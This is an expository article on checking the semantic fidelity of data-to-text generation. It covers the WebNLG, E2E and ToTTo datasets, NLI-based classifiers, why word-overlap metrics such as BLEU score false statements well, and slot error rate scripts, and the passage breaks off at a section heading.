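# Checking generated text against structured data: semantic-fidelity classifiers and the limits of word-overlap metrics

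## Structured data, generated text and the errors between them

In data-to-text generation, a program writes text from non-linguistic data, called its structured source. It may turn a weather model's output into a forecast, a patient's readings into a summary for a clinician, or a basketball game's statistics into a match report.

Older programs used rules and templates that engineers wrote by hand. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) point out in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* that a false statement in the output of these programs meant a bug in the code or a mistake in the data. Neural systems learn the task from pairs of data and text. They produce fluent text and need less manual work, but they sometimes leave facts out, change them, or add facts that the data do not contain. Thomson and colleagues cite an industry panel's warning that even a few errors can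 make users lose trust in a system and stop using it.

Today the generator may be a general language model given only an instruction. The prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) requires a fluent sentence or two expressing all the given facts, with exact numbers and dates and no additions or inferences. The model may not follow the instruction, so a person or a program still has to compare the text with the data.

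### What goes in and what comes out

Sources include tables, knowledge graphs, database queries and several notations for the meaning of sentences (*A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, 2024). Most of the evidence on fidelity comes from a handful of datasets.

Each source in WebNLG is a set of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. A triple expresses one fact as a subject, predicate and object. In an example from *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), three triples give the birth date, birthplace and occupation of John E Blaha, and the matching text expresses all three in one sentence, ending with "worked as a fighter pilot". The collection has 25,298 pairs of data and text in 15 categories, from airports to politicians. The texts need not repeat the words of the data, so a checker has to recognise, for example, that "is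 American" expresses the same fact as a triple with the predicate *nationality* and the object *USA*.

E2E pairs more than 50,000 restaurant descriptions with attribute-value data such as *area: riverside*. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) describe in *The E2E Dataset* how they collected the descriptions from crowd workers, who saw the data as pictures and could skip any value they thought unimportant. In a sample of 50 descriptions, 22% left something out and 18% added something. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints an E2E description of a pub serving "delicious Tuscan Beef for the cheap price of £10.50". The data for that pub list English food and a cheap price range but don't mention beef or £10.50.

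Human-written texts can therefore be unfaithful too, which is a problem when they serve as reference texts, the standard against which a metric compares generated text. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, repaired the collection by changing the data to fit the texts. Where a writer had placed a coffee shop in the city centre but the data listed it by the river, their script changed the data. The resulting dataset, Cleaned E2E, still contains errors. When they checked 200 of the repaired training pairs by hand, they found mistakes in 39.

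*ViGGO* (Juraska, Bowden and Walker, 2019) contains about 6,900 utterances about video games. Each has attribute-value pairs and one of nine dialogue acts, which specify the utterance's purpose, such as to inform, recommend or give an opinion. For example, *rating: poor* can become "one of the worst games I've ever played". Some studies also use LDC2017T10, a set of sentences from news and weblogs. The source for each sentence is a meaning graph, a network of concepts that records who does what to whom.

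The remaining datasets pair text with tables. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 120,000 examples from Wikipedia, each pairing a few highlighted table cells (the median is 3 out of 87) with a one-sentence description. Annotators took real Wikipedia sentences and removed whatever the table did not support. RotoWire, from *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017), pairs basketball statistics with professional game summaries. Each game has about 628 records, and each summary has about 337 words.

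### Four sentences about one pub

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, illustrate their method with a source of two facts, which will serve as a running example:

(Blue Spice, eat_type, pub)
(Blue Spice, area, riverside)

A text has semantic fidelity if it states everything it should take from the source and nothing the source does not support. "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area" meets both conditions.

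"Blue Spice is in the riverside area" has an omission. Every word of it is right, and the pub has gone missing.

If the data places Blue Spice by the riverside, "Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre" is a contradicted statement, meaning that it conflicts with the source. The error here is a wrong value, but a contradiction can also come from reversed roles, as when a report says the losing team won. The sentence also omits the riverside, so a checker that goes through the data fact by fact may report an omission as well as the contradiction, or only an omission. Treating the sentence as a contradiction assumes that a pub stands in only one area. A person can have two occupations, so a second occupation in a text about John E Blaha would not conflict with the first.

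"Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area" includes a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Researchers usually call such a claim a hallucination or an addition, though it may well be true. Thomson and colleagues separate fidelity to the data from accuracy about the world. Their example is a record that lists a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without a location. A report that places the game in Memphis adds to the record but is nearly always correct. They chose to judge basketball reports by accuracy about the world. Most automatic checks can use only the source, so they can flag a true statement, and they will pass a false one if the source has the same mistake.

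Papers name these errors differently. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, combines earlier schemes into omission, addition and substitution, where a substitution is roughly a contradicted value. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, add repetition, which is more a fault of style than of fact. Definitions also vary. Huidrom defines semantic consistency as the input entailing everything in the output. Taken literally, this definition would accept the sentence that leaves out the pub, although Huidrom counts omissions as errors.

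The most common type of error depends on the task and the training data. Dušek and colleagues trained TGen, a neural generator, on the original E2E data and read 100 of its outputs. They found 22 missing facts, no added facts and no wrong values. When they trained it on the fully cleaned data, no facts were missing. When they removed only the added facts from the training data, 23 were missing, so the generator apparently omitted facts because the human-written training texts did. Researchers studying sports reports, by contrast, have mostly complained of invented content.

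Newer generators do better, but it is hard to say by how much. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used two language models to judge the faithfulness of WebNLG texts. Its figures are apparently the percentage of inputs whose text the judge rejected. On inputs of five triples, the older T5-Large scored 30.9 with one judge and 24.2 with the other, while GPT-5 mini scored 11.3 and 3.4. GPT-5 mini did better with both judges, but its two scores differ by a factor of about three.

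### When leaving a fact out is an error

A basketball report need not mention all 628 records. Thomson and colleagues point out that a 300-word text cannot convey a thousand data points, so it must omit some. Whether the writer chose the most useful facts is a question of content selection, the choice of what to say, rather than accuracy.

An omission is an error only relative to a list of facts that the text had to state. The datasets differ in whether such a list exists:

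| Dataset | Source | What the text should state |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 1–7 triples | All of it |
| E2E | 3–8 attribute-value pairs | What the writer thought useful |
| Cleaned E2E | The same, edited to fit the text | All of it |
| ViGGO | A dialogue act and 1–8 attribute-value pairs | All of it |
| ToTTo | A table with highlighted cells | The highlighted cells |
| RotoWire | About 628 game records | A selection the writer makes |

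Omissions are hard to judge in the original E2E dataset because its writers could skip values. If a generated text leaves out the price range, that might be an error or an editorial decision, and the data doesn't show which. Juraska and colleagues banned omissions from ViGGO partly because they make evaluation ambiguous. They also argued that a system with no earlier conversation to draw on has no grounds for leaving anything out.

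Dušek and Kasner recommend checking for both missing and extra facts when the text should state everything in the data. When the generator chooses which facts to include, they recommend either checking only for extra content or identifying the chosen facts and running the two-way check on those. A two-way check against the full data would mark every competent game summary as faulty, because such summaries leave some facts out.

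Human evaluation has moved towards the same distinctions. According to *XQDT* (2026), judges in the 2017 WebNLG evaluation gave a single rating for semantic adequacy. The 2020 edition split this rating into correctness, coverage and relevance, and judges in the 2023 edition answered explicit questions about omissions and additions.

### Encoders and natural language inference

Many of the checks use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers for a later decision but does not generate text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder design that most of them follow. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps that design and improves the training.

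To compare the Blue Spice data with a sentence, the program first splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It joins them into a single sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator between the data and the sentence. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which the encoder recomputes layer by layer. In every layer, self-attention updates each token's vector with information from all the other tokens, on both sides of the separator. The encoder can therefore compare the two texts, because the vector for "centre" in the sentence can depend on "riverside" in the data.

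After the last layer the program takes the vector *h* of the front marker and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

The classifier's verdict is the label with the highest probability. This takes a single pass through the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, so the classifier is fast.

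The network learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict hidden tokens in ordinary text (over 160 gigabytes for RoBERTa) from the words on either side. This doesn't teach it what an omission is, so developers then fine-tune it on labeled examples. A fidelity classifier is an encoder fine-tuned with labels that name fidelity errors. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sequences of at most 512 tokens, which is long enough for a pub with two attributes but not for a whole RotoWire game.

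Natural language inference (NLI) is an older task for which people fine-tune the same encoders. The input is a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if it conflicts with it, and *neutral* if neither holds. With the two Blue Spice facts as the premise, the faithful sentence should be labelled entailment, the city-centre sentence contradiction and the family-friendly one neutral. The sentence that leaves out the pub also counts as entailment, because it follows from the data. Catching the omission requires using the sentence as the premise and checking whether "Blue Spice is a pub" follows from it.

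### Scoring the checker

Researchers test a checker by comparing its output with labels they trust, usually from people. By convention, this field treats errors as the positive class, so a true positive is a faulty text that the checker flags, and a false positive is a correct text that it flags.

Take 100 texts, of which 20 have an error. A checker flags 25 texts, and 15 of those really are faulty.

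- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are faulty: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of faulty texts that the checker flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here 0.67. It stays low if either one is low.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% here: 15 correct alarms and 70 correct passes. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that never flagged anything would reach 80%. With more than two labels, researchers often use macro-averaged F1, the plain average of each label's F1, so that a rare error type counts as much as a common one.

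Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same checker is given 1,000 texts of which only 20 are faulty, it still catches 15, but at the same false-alarm rate it also flags about 122 good texts, and its precision drops to about 0.11. Dušek and Kasner's results include a real case, a component of TGen that estimates which facts a text expresses. It caught nearly every faulty text in both of their expert-labelled samples, but its precision was 0.41 on human-written E2E texts, where faults were common, and 0.12 on TGen's output, where they were rare. A checker with an unchanged false-alarm rate therefore becomes less useful as generators improve.

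Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement one would expect if both sides kept their overall rates but gave out their labels at random, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the example of 100 texts, *p*ₒ is 0.85. The checker flags 25% of texts and people find fault with 20%, so *p*ₑ = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, and κ is 0.57. The checker that flags nothing has a κ of zero. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between people, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two raters. When three ToTTo annotators highlighted the cells that support a sentence, they chose exactly the same set 74% of the time, and Parikh and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.856. By a common convention, values above 0.81 count as almost perfect agreement.

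Some checkers, and word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, give a score instead of a label. Researchers then report the correlation between these scores and human ratings, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's uses only the rank order. If a checker gives three texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and people give them 3, 2.5 and 1, Spearman's correlation is 1 because both rank the texts in the same order. It would still be 1 if all three texts contained an error, because correlation doesn't involve a threshold between acceptable and faulty texts.

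## Word-overlap metrics and why a false statement can score well

Checking outputs by hand is slow, so researchers have long used programs that compare each generated text with a reference text. A word-overlap metric computes a score from the number of words and word sequences the two texts share. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed the best-known one, *BLEU*, for machine translation, where human evaluation could take weeks or months and developers wanted to see the effect of daily changes to their systems.

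The paper that introduced BLEU suggested that it might also suit summarization and similar tasks, and researchers in data-to-text generation adopted it. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that BLEU and ROUGE, a similar metric, were still the most used. In 77% of the cases where a paper used a metric, the paper gave no reason for choosing it.

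### How BLEU computes its score

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words. For each *n* from one to four, BLEU computes the *n*-gram precision, *p*ₙ, which is the share of the generated text's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference.

A plain count of matching words can give a useless output a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven output words occur in the reference, so the plain precision is 7/7. BLEU instead clips each *n*-gram's match count at the number of times the *n*-gram occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

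Precision also favours short texts, because a program that outputs only a few safe words makes few mistakes. A brevity penalty, BP, offsets this. With *c* words in the generated text and *r* in the reference,

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. If any of the four precisions is zero, the score is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. A zero precision is common when scoring a single sentence, so many implementations smooth the score by replacing the zero with a small number.

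*ROUGE* (2004), a set of metrics for summaries, divides by the length of the reference instead, so it measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. It counts single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order (ROUGE-L). *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words, including those that share a stem or are synonyms. It weights recall nine times as heavily as precision and lowers the score by up to half when the matched words are scattered.

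### Seven sentences about Blue Spice

Take "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area" as the reference, and suppose a generator writes "restaurant" in place of "pub". Eight of the nine words still match. The wrong word also breaks two of the eight pairs, three of the seven three-word sequences and four of the six four-word sequences, which leaves precisions of 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6. The two texts are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and

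BLEU = (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.60

"Near the river you will find a pub called Blue Spice" expresses both facts correctly. Five of its eleven words match the reference, as do two of its ten word pairs, "a pub" and "Blue Spice". No three-word sequence matches, so *p*₃ is zero, and without smoothing BLEU is zero too.

The same arithmetic gives these scores for other sentences about the pub:

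| Generated text | Error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Green Spice is a pub in the riverside area | Wrong name | 0.86 |
| Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre | Wrong area | 0.73 |
| Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area | Unsupported statement | 0.66 |
| Blue Spice is a restaurant in the riverside area | Wrong type | 0.60 |
| Blue Spice is in the riverside area | Omission | 0.45 |
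| Blue Spice is a riverside pub | None | 0.34 |
| Near the river you will find a pub called Blue Spice | None | 0 |

All five faulty sentences score above both faithful ones. Getting the pub's name wrong lowers the score least, because a word at the start of a sentence belongs to fewer sequences than a word in the middle. The city-centre sentence has two wrong words, but they are both at the end, so it still scores higher than the one with "restaurant".

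ROUGE and METEOR narrow the gap but still score the "restaurant" sentence above the "near the river" paraphrase. ROUGE-1 recall is 0.89 for the "restaurant" sentence and 0.56 for the paraphrase. The METEOR scores, computed with Banerjee and Lavie's original formula, are 0.88 and 0.48.

A single error also lowers the score less in a longer text. If a 40-word text copies its reference except for one wrong word in the middle, the precisions are 39/40, 37/39, 35/38 and 33/37, and BLEU is about 0.93. With one such error, a 337-word basketball summary (the average length in RotoWire) would score above 0.99, even if the wrong word were the winning team's name.

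### Why the score and the facts come apart

BLEU gives every word the same weight. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) includes an example in which the reference calls *Don Fulgencio* "a 1950 Argentinian film" and a model wrote "a 1950 Argentine film". BLEU counts "Argentine" as a wrong word, and the sentence scores about 0.64, ignoring punctuation. "A 1950 Brazilian film" would get the same score, even though it is false.

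Harmless rewording can greatly lower a word-overlap score. *From Table to Cell* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables. On a subset of 185 questions, a language model judged 81 of the answers correct even though their BLEU was below 0.05. Many of the answers were bare facts, while the references were full sentences. The system reached the paper's main result, a BLEU of 32.63 out of 100, only after a second language model rewrote the fragments as sentences without seeing the references.

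The calculation also never uses the structured source. Replacing the Blue Spice data with another pub's would leave every score in the table above unchanged. Suppose the source included a third fact, that the pub is family-friendly, and the reference writer omitted it, as E2E writers were free to do. The family-friendly sentence would then be the only complete one, but it would still score 0.66.

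References can also contain things that are not in the data. A generator that keeps to the data cannot match the words "delicious Tuscan Beef" in the E2E description, so it loses points. Merimi and colleagues give another example, in which the source has the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn. The reference says that Alma Jodorowsky had the role, but her name appears nowhere in those cells. It was probably in the title of the Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the highlighted cells. A model that leaves out her name matches less of this reference than one that happens to guess it. PARENT, a later metric, therefore counts overlap with the table as well as the reference.

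*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) argues that word-based metrics assume the references are correct and complete, and that neither assumption holds for crowdsourced data. One of the paper's restaurant references reads "Fifth Floor does not allow childs", and a generator that learned this mistake would get credit for it.

### Early tests against human ratings

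These weaknesses would matter little if the scores still followed human judgement, as the first results suggested. Papineni and colleagues scored five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three by commercial programs and two by people. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for ten native English speakers and 0.96 for ten native Chinese speakers. Each figure rests on five data points, with a wide gap between the programs and the human translators. The English speakers also judged only readability and fluency, so the 0.99 is not evidence about fidelity.

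*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, traces doubts about these metrics back to 2003. Novikova and colleagues ran the most thorough early test for data-to-text generation. They collected ratings for 2,460 texts about restaurants and hotels, written by three generators that had learned the task from data. They also computed 21 metrics, some of which measured only grammar or readability. Crowd workers rated informativeness, meaning whether the text gave all the useful information in the data, on a six-point scale.

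For each pairing of a generator with a dataset, the researchers identified the word-based metric that best matched human ratings. Its Spearman correlation with rated informativeness ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. In their sanity check, a random number also reached a correlation of 0.09. The 0.30 came from BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, but on the same data the number of words per sentence had a correlation of 0.33. Some of the metrics give more weight to rarer words, which should help with names and values, but most of the word-based metrics did not differ significantly from one another.

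One output read "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and the reference was "the donatello has internet". People gave the output the full six points. The word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, gave it an average of 1.4, and gave 1.1 to another output that mostly repeated "i but i but".

Overlap metrics did detect some failures. Among texts that people had rated as uninformative, the correlations rose to between 0.3 and 0.5, while among average and good texts they barely reached 0.2. But low ratings made up no more than 7% of the total. Newer generators rarely produce gibberish, so most of their outputs probably fall in the range where these metrics are weakest. Informativeness is also only part of fidelity, and the crowd workers were asked about missing information, not about false or added facts.

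Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, borrowed a method from clinical medicine, where a trial may measure viral load instead of survival if earlier studies have shown that viral load predicts survival. He collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers and classed them as high (0.85 or above), medium (0.70 to 0.85) or low (below 0.70). The correlations were mostly medium or high only for whole machine translation systems. For other language generation, they were poor for both systems and single texts.

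Even for translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely from year to year. For English-to-German news translation in an annual competition, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all of those correlations were low or negative. Reiter concluded that developers of translation systems could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas, but that the evidence did not support using it for other kinds of generation or for judging individual texts.

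The WebNLG results from the same period are more favourable to word-overlap metrics. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) examined the texts that nine systems had produced for each of 223 inputs. Crowd workers rated the texts for semantic adequacy on a three-point scale, and the metrics compared each text with an average of three references. Across individual texts, METEOR had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the adequacy ratings. Dušek and Kasner cite a correlation of 0.59 for BLEU from the same study, close to the 0.63 they report for their own entailment check, which needs no references.

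Those numbers are far from zero, so overlap with good references carries some information about fidelity. Having several references helps, because a correct paraphrase is more likely to match one of them. The spread in quality among the 2017 systems probably helped too, since garbled text gets low scores from both people and BLEU. Some of the agreement has little to do with facts. Dušek and Kasner examined cases where their check and the crowd disagreed, and found that people tended to give accurate texts lower marks for bad grammar or poor organisation.

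With a rank correlation of 0.59, BLEU accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human ranking (0.59² ≈ 0.35). METEOR accounts for about half. Correlations don't measure what share of faulty texts a user would catch.

### Comparing vectors instead of words

BERTScore and BLEURT address the problem with paraphrases. BERTScore uses an encoder such as BERT to compute a vector for every token in the generated text and the reference. It then matches each generated token to the reference token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The average of these similarities is the precision. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, and the two are combined into an F1 score. "River" can partly match "riverside", so the "near the river" sentence no longer scores zero.

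BLEURT is an encoder fine-tuned to predict the rating a person would give. Its training data were pairs of sentences, some with artificial alterations and some with human ratings. Sentence-BERT instead turns each sentence into a single vector, and two sentences are compared through their vectors.

BERTScore will probably have trouble with wrong values. Encoders learn from context, and "pub" and "restaurant" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close. BERTScore also averages over all the tokens. If the eight correct words in the "restaurant" sentence have a similarity of 1 and the wrong one has 0.8, the average is 0.98. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, likewise warns that false content can get high scores from both overlap metrics and metrics like BERTScore.

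Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, ran the broadest recent comparison. They applied 29 methods to two sets of 100 data-text pairs, each with three human ratings on the WebNLG adequacy scale. One set came from the 2017 WebNLG evaluation. The researchers built the other from new triples about people and cities and the output of five generators, so that none of the methods could have seen it in training. These are the Pearson correlations with the average human rating:

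| Method | WebNLG 2017 pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE, nine variants | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Share of words in common (Jaccard, Dice) | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| BERTScore, three variants | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Sentence-BERT, four variants | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Three prompted judges, averaged | 0.37 | 0.72 |

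The researchers calculated these figures after replacing bars and underscores in the triples with spaces. With the raw triples, BLEU had a correlation of 0.40 on the new pairs instead of 0.13, and the averaged judges reached 0.64 on the 2017 pairs.

The embedding metrics and BLEURT agree with people better than word overlap does, by a wide margin on the new pairs. The order among them is less certain. With 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.43 to 0.70, and BLEURT's lead over BERTScore on the new pairs is small compared with the width of that interval. No method's correlation exceeded 0.73, and Huidrom and colleagues note that correlations over 0.8 are common when both input and output are text.

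The study used BLEU to measure overlap between the generated text and the input data, without using references. The second Blue Spice triple, for example, reads "Blue Spice area riverside" after cleaning, and hardly any good sentence shares a four-word sequence with that. The 0.20 for BLEU on the 2017 pairs therefore doesn't contradict Shimorina's findings, which came from the same human evaluation but used references. The study also didn't include a dedicated fidelity classifier or an entailment check, so it can't show whether BLEURT or the prompted judges would beat one.

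### A higher BLEU with less support from the table

Correlations average over many texts, good and bad. Merimi and colleagues asked more specifically whether a change that raises BLEU also makes the text more faithful. They used 500 tables from ToTTo and several language models, mainly LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right.

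The researchers gave the model zero, one, three, five or ten demonstrations, each consisting of another table and its reference. A program chose the tables most similar to the input table. The researchers compared the output with the reference using BLEU and BERTScore. To measure how well the source supported the output, they used an NLI model with the table as premise and the generated sentence as hypothesis, and averaged the probability of entailment.

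| LLaDA | BLEU (0–100) | BERTScore | Entailment by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 11.3 | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| One | 21.5 | 0.913 | 0.62 |
| Five | 22.0 | 0.917 | 0.52 |
| Ten | 20.7 | 0.918 | 0.57 |

BLEU nearly doubled while entailment fell by a third. BERTScore rose along with BLEU, so on this evidence comparing vectors does not prevent a false statement from scoring well. With one demonstration, LLaDA fine-tuned on ToTTo reached a BLEU of 24.2, the highest in the study, but its entailment was 0.36, against 0.62 for the model without fine-tuning.

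One of the examples suggests how this can happen. The cells contain the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role Sagar Alias Jacky, but no actor. The reference says that Mohanlal played the part. After five demonstrations, LLaDA wrote a similar sentence but credited Sivaji Ganesan. Demonstrations teach a model what ToTTo references look like, and many of those references begin with a person's name. If a model copies that form when the cells contain no name, it has to supply one itself. The rest of its sentence gains overlap with the reference, but the name adds a fact that the table doesn't support.

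The entailment score is imperfect, though. The cells name no actor, so the sentence about Sivaji Ganesan should be labelled neutral, but the NLI model gave contradiction a probability above 0.999. The check also tests only whether the cells entail the text, not the reverse, so it doesn't penalise omissions. Some of the fall from 0.78 may therefore come from texts that state more.

Merimi and colleagues also read 30 outputs per model, all from the setting with three demonstrations. They judged 47% of LLaDA's outputs faithful but only 27% of the fine-tuned version's, even though the fine-tuned version had the higher BLEU score (23.3 against 21.8). The sample is small, and the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant in a text-by-text test. Nobody checked the outputs without demonstrations by hand, so the fall in entailment from 0.78 has no human confirmation.

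Two much older and weaker models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had no faithful outputs among their 30 and received BLEU scores of 2.9 and 4.0. BLEU clearly distinguished these unusable systems from the usable ones.

### Comparing systems over a corpus

Defenders of overlap metrics can reply that the metrics were never meant to score single sentences. Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus. In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". It loses points unfairly, but every other system also does at some point, and these errors should even out over hundreds of sentences. BLEU also costs almost nothing to run, and the same program always gives the same text the same score, which a panel of crowd workers may not.

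The argument has some support in translation. Banerjee and Lavie compared seven Chinese-to-English systems and found a correlation of 0.82 between the systems' BLEU scores and their average human ratings. METEOR reached 0.96, and plain word recall, the share of the reference's words that the translation contains, reached 0.94. These high correlations depend on averaging over many sentences, since METEOR's sentence-level correlation averaged only 0.33 on the same Chinese data.

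Using these metrics to compare whole systems works less well for data-to-text generation. When Shimorina compared the nine WebNLG systems this way, the only significant correlation between a metric and a human rating was METEOR's with semantic adequacy. With nine data points, a real correlation can easily fail to reach significance, so BLEU's result is only weak evidence against it. Novikova and colleagues described the metrics as reliable for comparing systems. In their study, the overlap metrics and the average human ratings of informativeness did favour the same generator on all three datasets, but each dataset had only two generators to compare.

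*XQDT* recomputed the correlations with the WebNLG 2017 ratings using more recent tools. BLEU's correlations (apparently Pearson's) were higher than in Shimorina's study, at 0.78 over texts and 0.77 over systems. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it may be a different version of BLEU or a different way of pooling the texts. Data-QuestEval, a metric that reads the source data, matched BLEU's 0.78 over texts but reached 0.95 over systems, even though comparing whole systems is supposed to be BLEU's strength.

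Averaging removes only the errors that affect all systems equally. If one generator habitually writes "a riverside pub" and another copies the crowd workers' phrasing, the first loses points on every sentence, and a larger test set measures the unfair gap more precisely but doesn't close it. Reiter raised this worry about neural systems in general. It applies strongly when a fine-tuned model, which has learned the style of the references, is compared with a general language model that hasn't.

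The scores are also harder to reproduce than they should be because, as Schmidtová and colleagues explain, "BLEU" covers several calculations with different parameters and incompatible results. About 64% of the papers that used BLEU did not say which implementation they had run. Using SacreBLEU, a standard version, solves this problem. Scores also depend on the number of references. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so a BLEU score means little unless the reader knows what it was computed on.

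A developer who changes a generator and tests it on the same data and references can still treat a sharp drop in BLEU as a sign that something broke. Novikova and colleagues recommend word-overlap metrics for finding cases where a system performs badly. A small rise in BLEU is much weaker evidence of improvement, and the ToTTo results show that even when the score rises a lot, the text can be less well supported by the data.

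Word overlap can work better when the output is compared with its source and the source is also text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested ways of finding errors in short highlights that a program had written from hotel descriptions. The share of words common to the highlight and the description had a correlation of 0.63 with the proportion of annotators who saw an error, and one of the newer entailment models reached 0.67. A highlight that takes its words from the description is likely to be right. Structured data offer fewer words to match. In E2E, a faithful text may express *price range: less than £20* as "cheap" and *family-friendly: no* as "adult-only", so a check against the data has to compare facts rather than words.

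## Metrics that extract facts and match them to the source

A check that compares facts must first find them in the text. Finding them is easiest when the data can take only a few values. *XQDT* counts 7 properties and 78 distinct entities in E2E, few enough for one person to write search patterns for all of them.

### Slot error rate

Each E2E attribute is a slot that holds a value, such as *riverside* in the slot *area*. A slot script has a search pattern for each value. The pattern for *riverside* might match "riverside", "by the river" and "near the river". The script runs every pattern over the text, lists the values it finds and compares the list with the source:

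slot error rate = (missing slots + added slots + wrong values) / slots in the source

Suppose a small script with patterns like these checks some texts against the two Blue Spice facts:

| Text | Values found | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area | pub, riverside | No errors | 0 |
| Blue Spice is in the riverside area | riverside | One missing | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre | pub, city centre | One wrong value | 0.5 |
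| Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area | pub, riverside, family-friendly | One added | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a pub on the waterfront | pub | One missing | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a riverside pub with live music | pub, riverside | No errors | 0 |

The waterfront sentence is faithful, but the script reports an omission because no pattern covers "waterfront". E2E has no slot for live music, so the script misses that unsupported statement. A slot script can therefore detect omissions and wrong values, but it detects unsupported statements only when they concern one of its slots.

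Dušek and colleagues used a script of this kind to repair E2E, after tuning its patterns on 500 examples. One crowd worker had described a coffee shop "with a price range of £20", where the data gave less than £20. No pattern matched the phrase, so the script treated the price as absent and deleted it from the data. Dušek and Kasner point out that a second script, from the Slug2Slug generator, searches a text only for facts that are in the source, so it can't detect additions. This script made mistakes in 60 of 200 human-written texts, but in only 20 if one ignores the value *restaurant*.

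Scripts do much better on the output of older generators than on human-written text. Dušek and colleagues' script got about a fifth of the human-written texts wrong but only 2 of 400 texts by the neural generator TGen, because neural generators tended to use common phrases. Current language models vary their wording more, so scripts probably make more errors on their output.

Training TGen on cleaned data instead of the original data cut the slot error rate measured by the script from 4.27% to 0.12%, but BLEU hardly changed (66.4 to 66.2).

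*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used a similar script to score the entries in a competition on E2E. Three systems had estimated error rates below 1.5%. Adapt, the system with the most varied output, had a higher rate, and the paper concludes that attempts at variety may hurt accuracy. The script could also account for some of the gap, because it is more likely to miss a fact when the wording is unusual.

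### Relations extracted by a trained model

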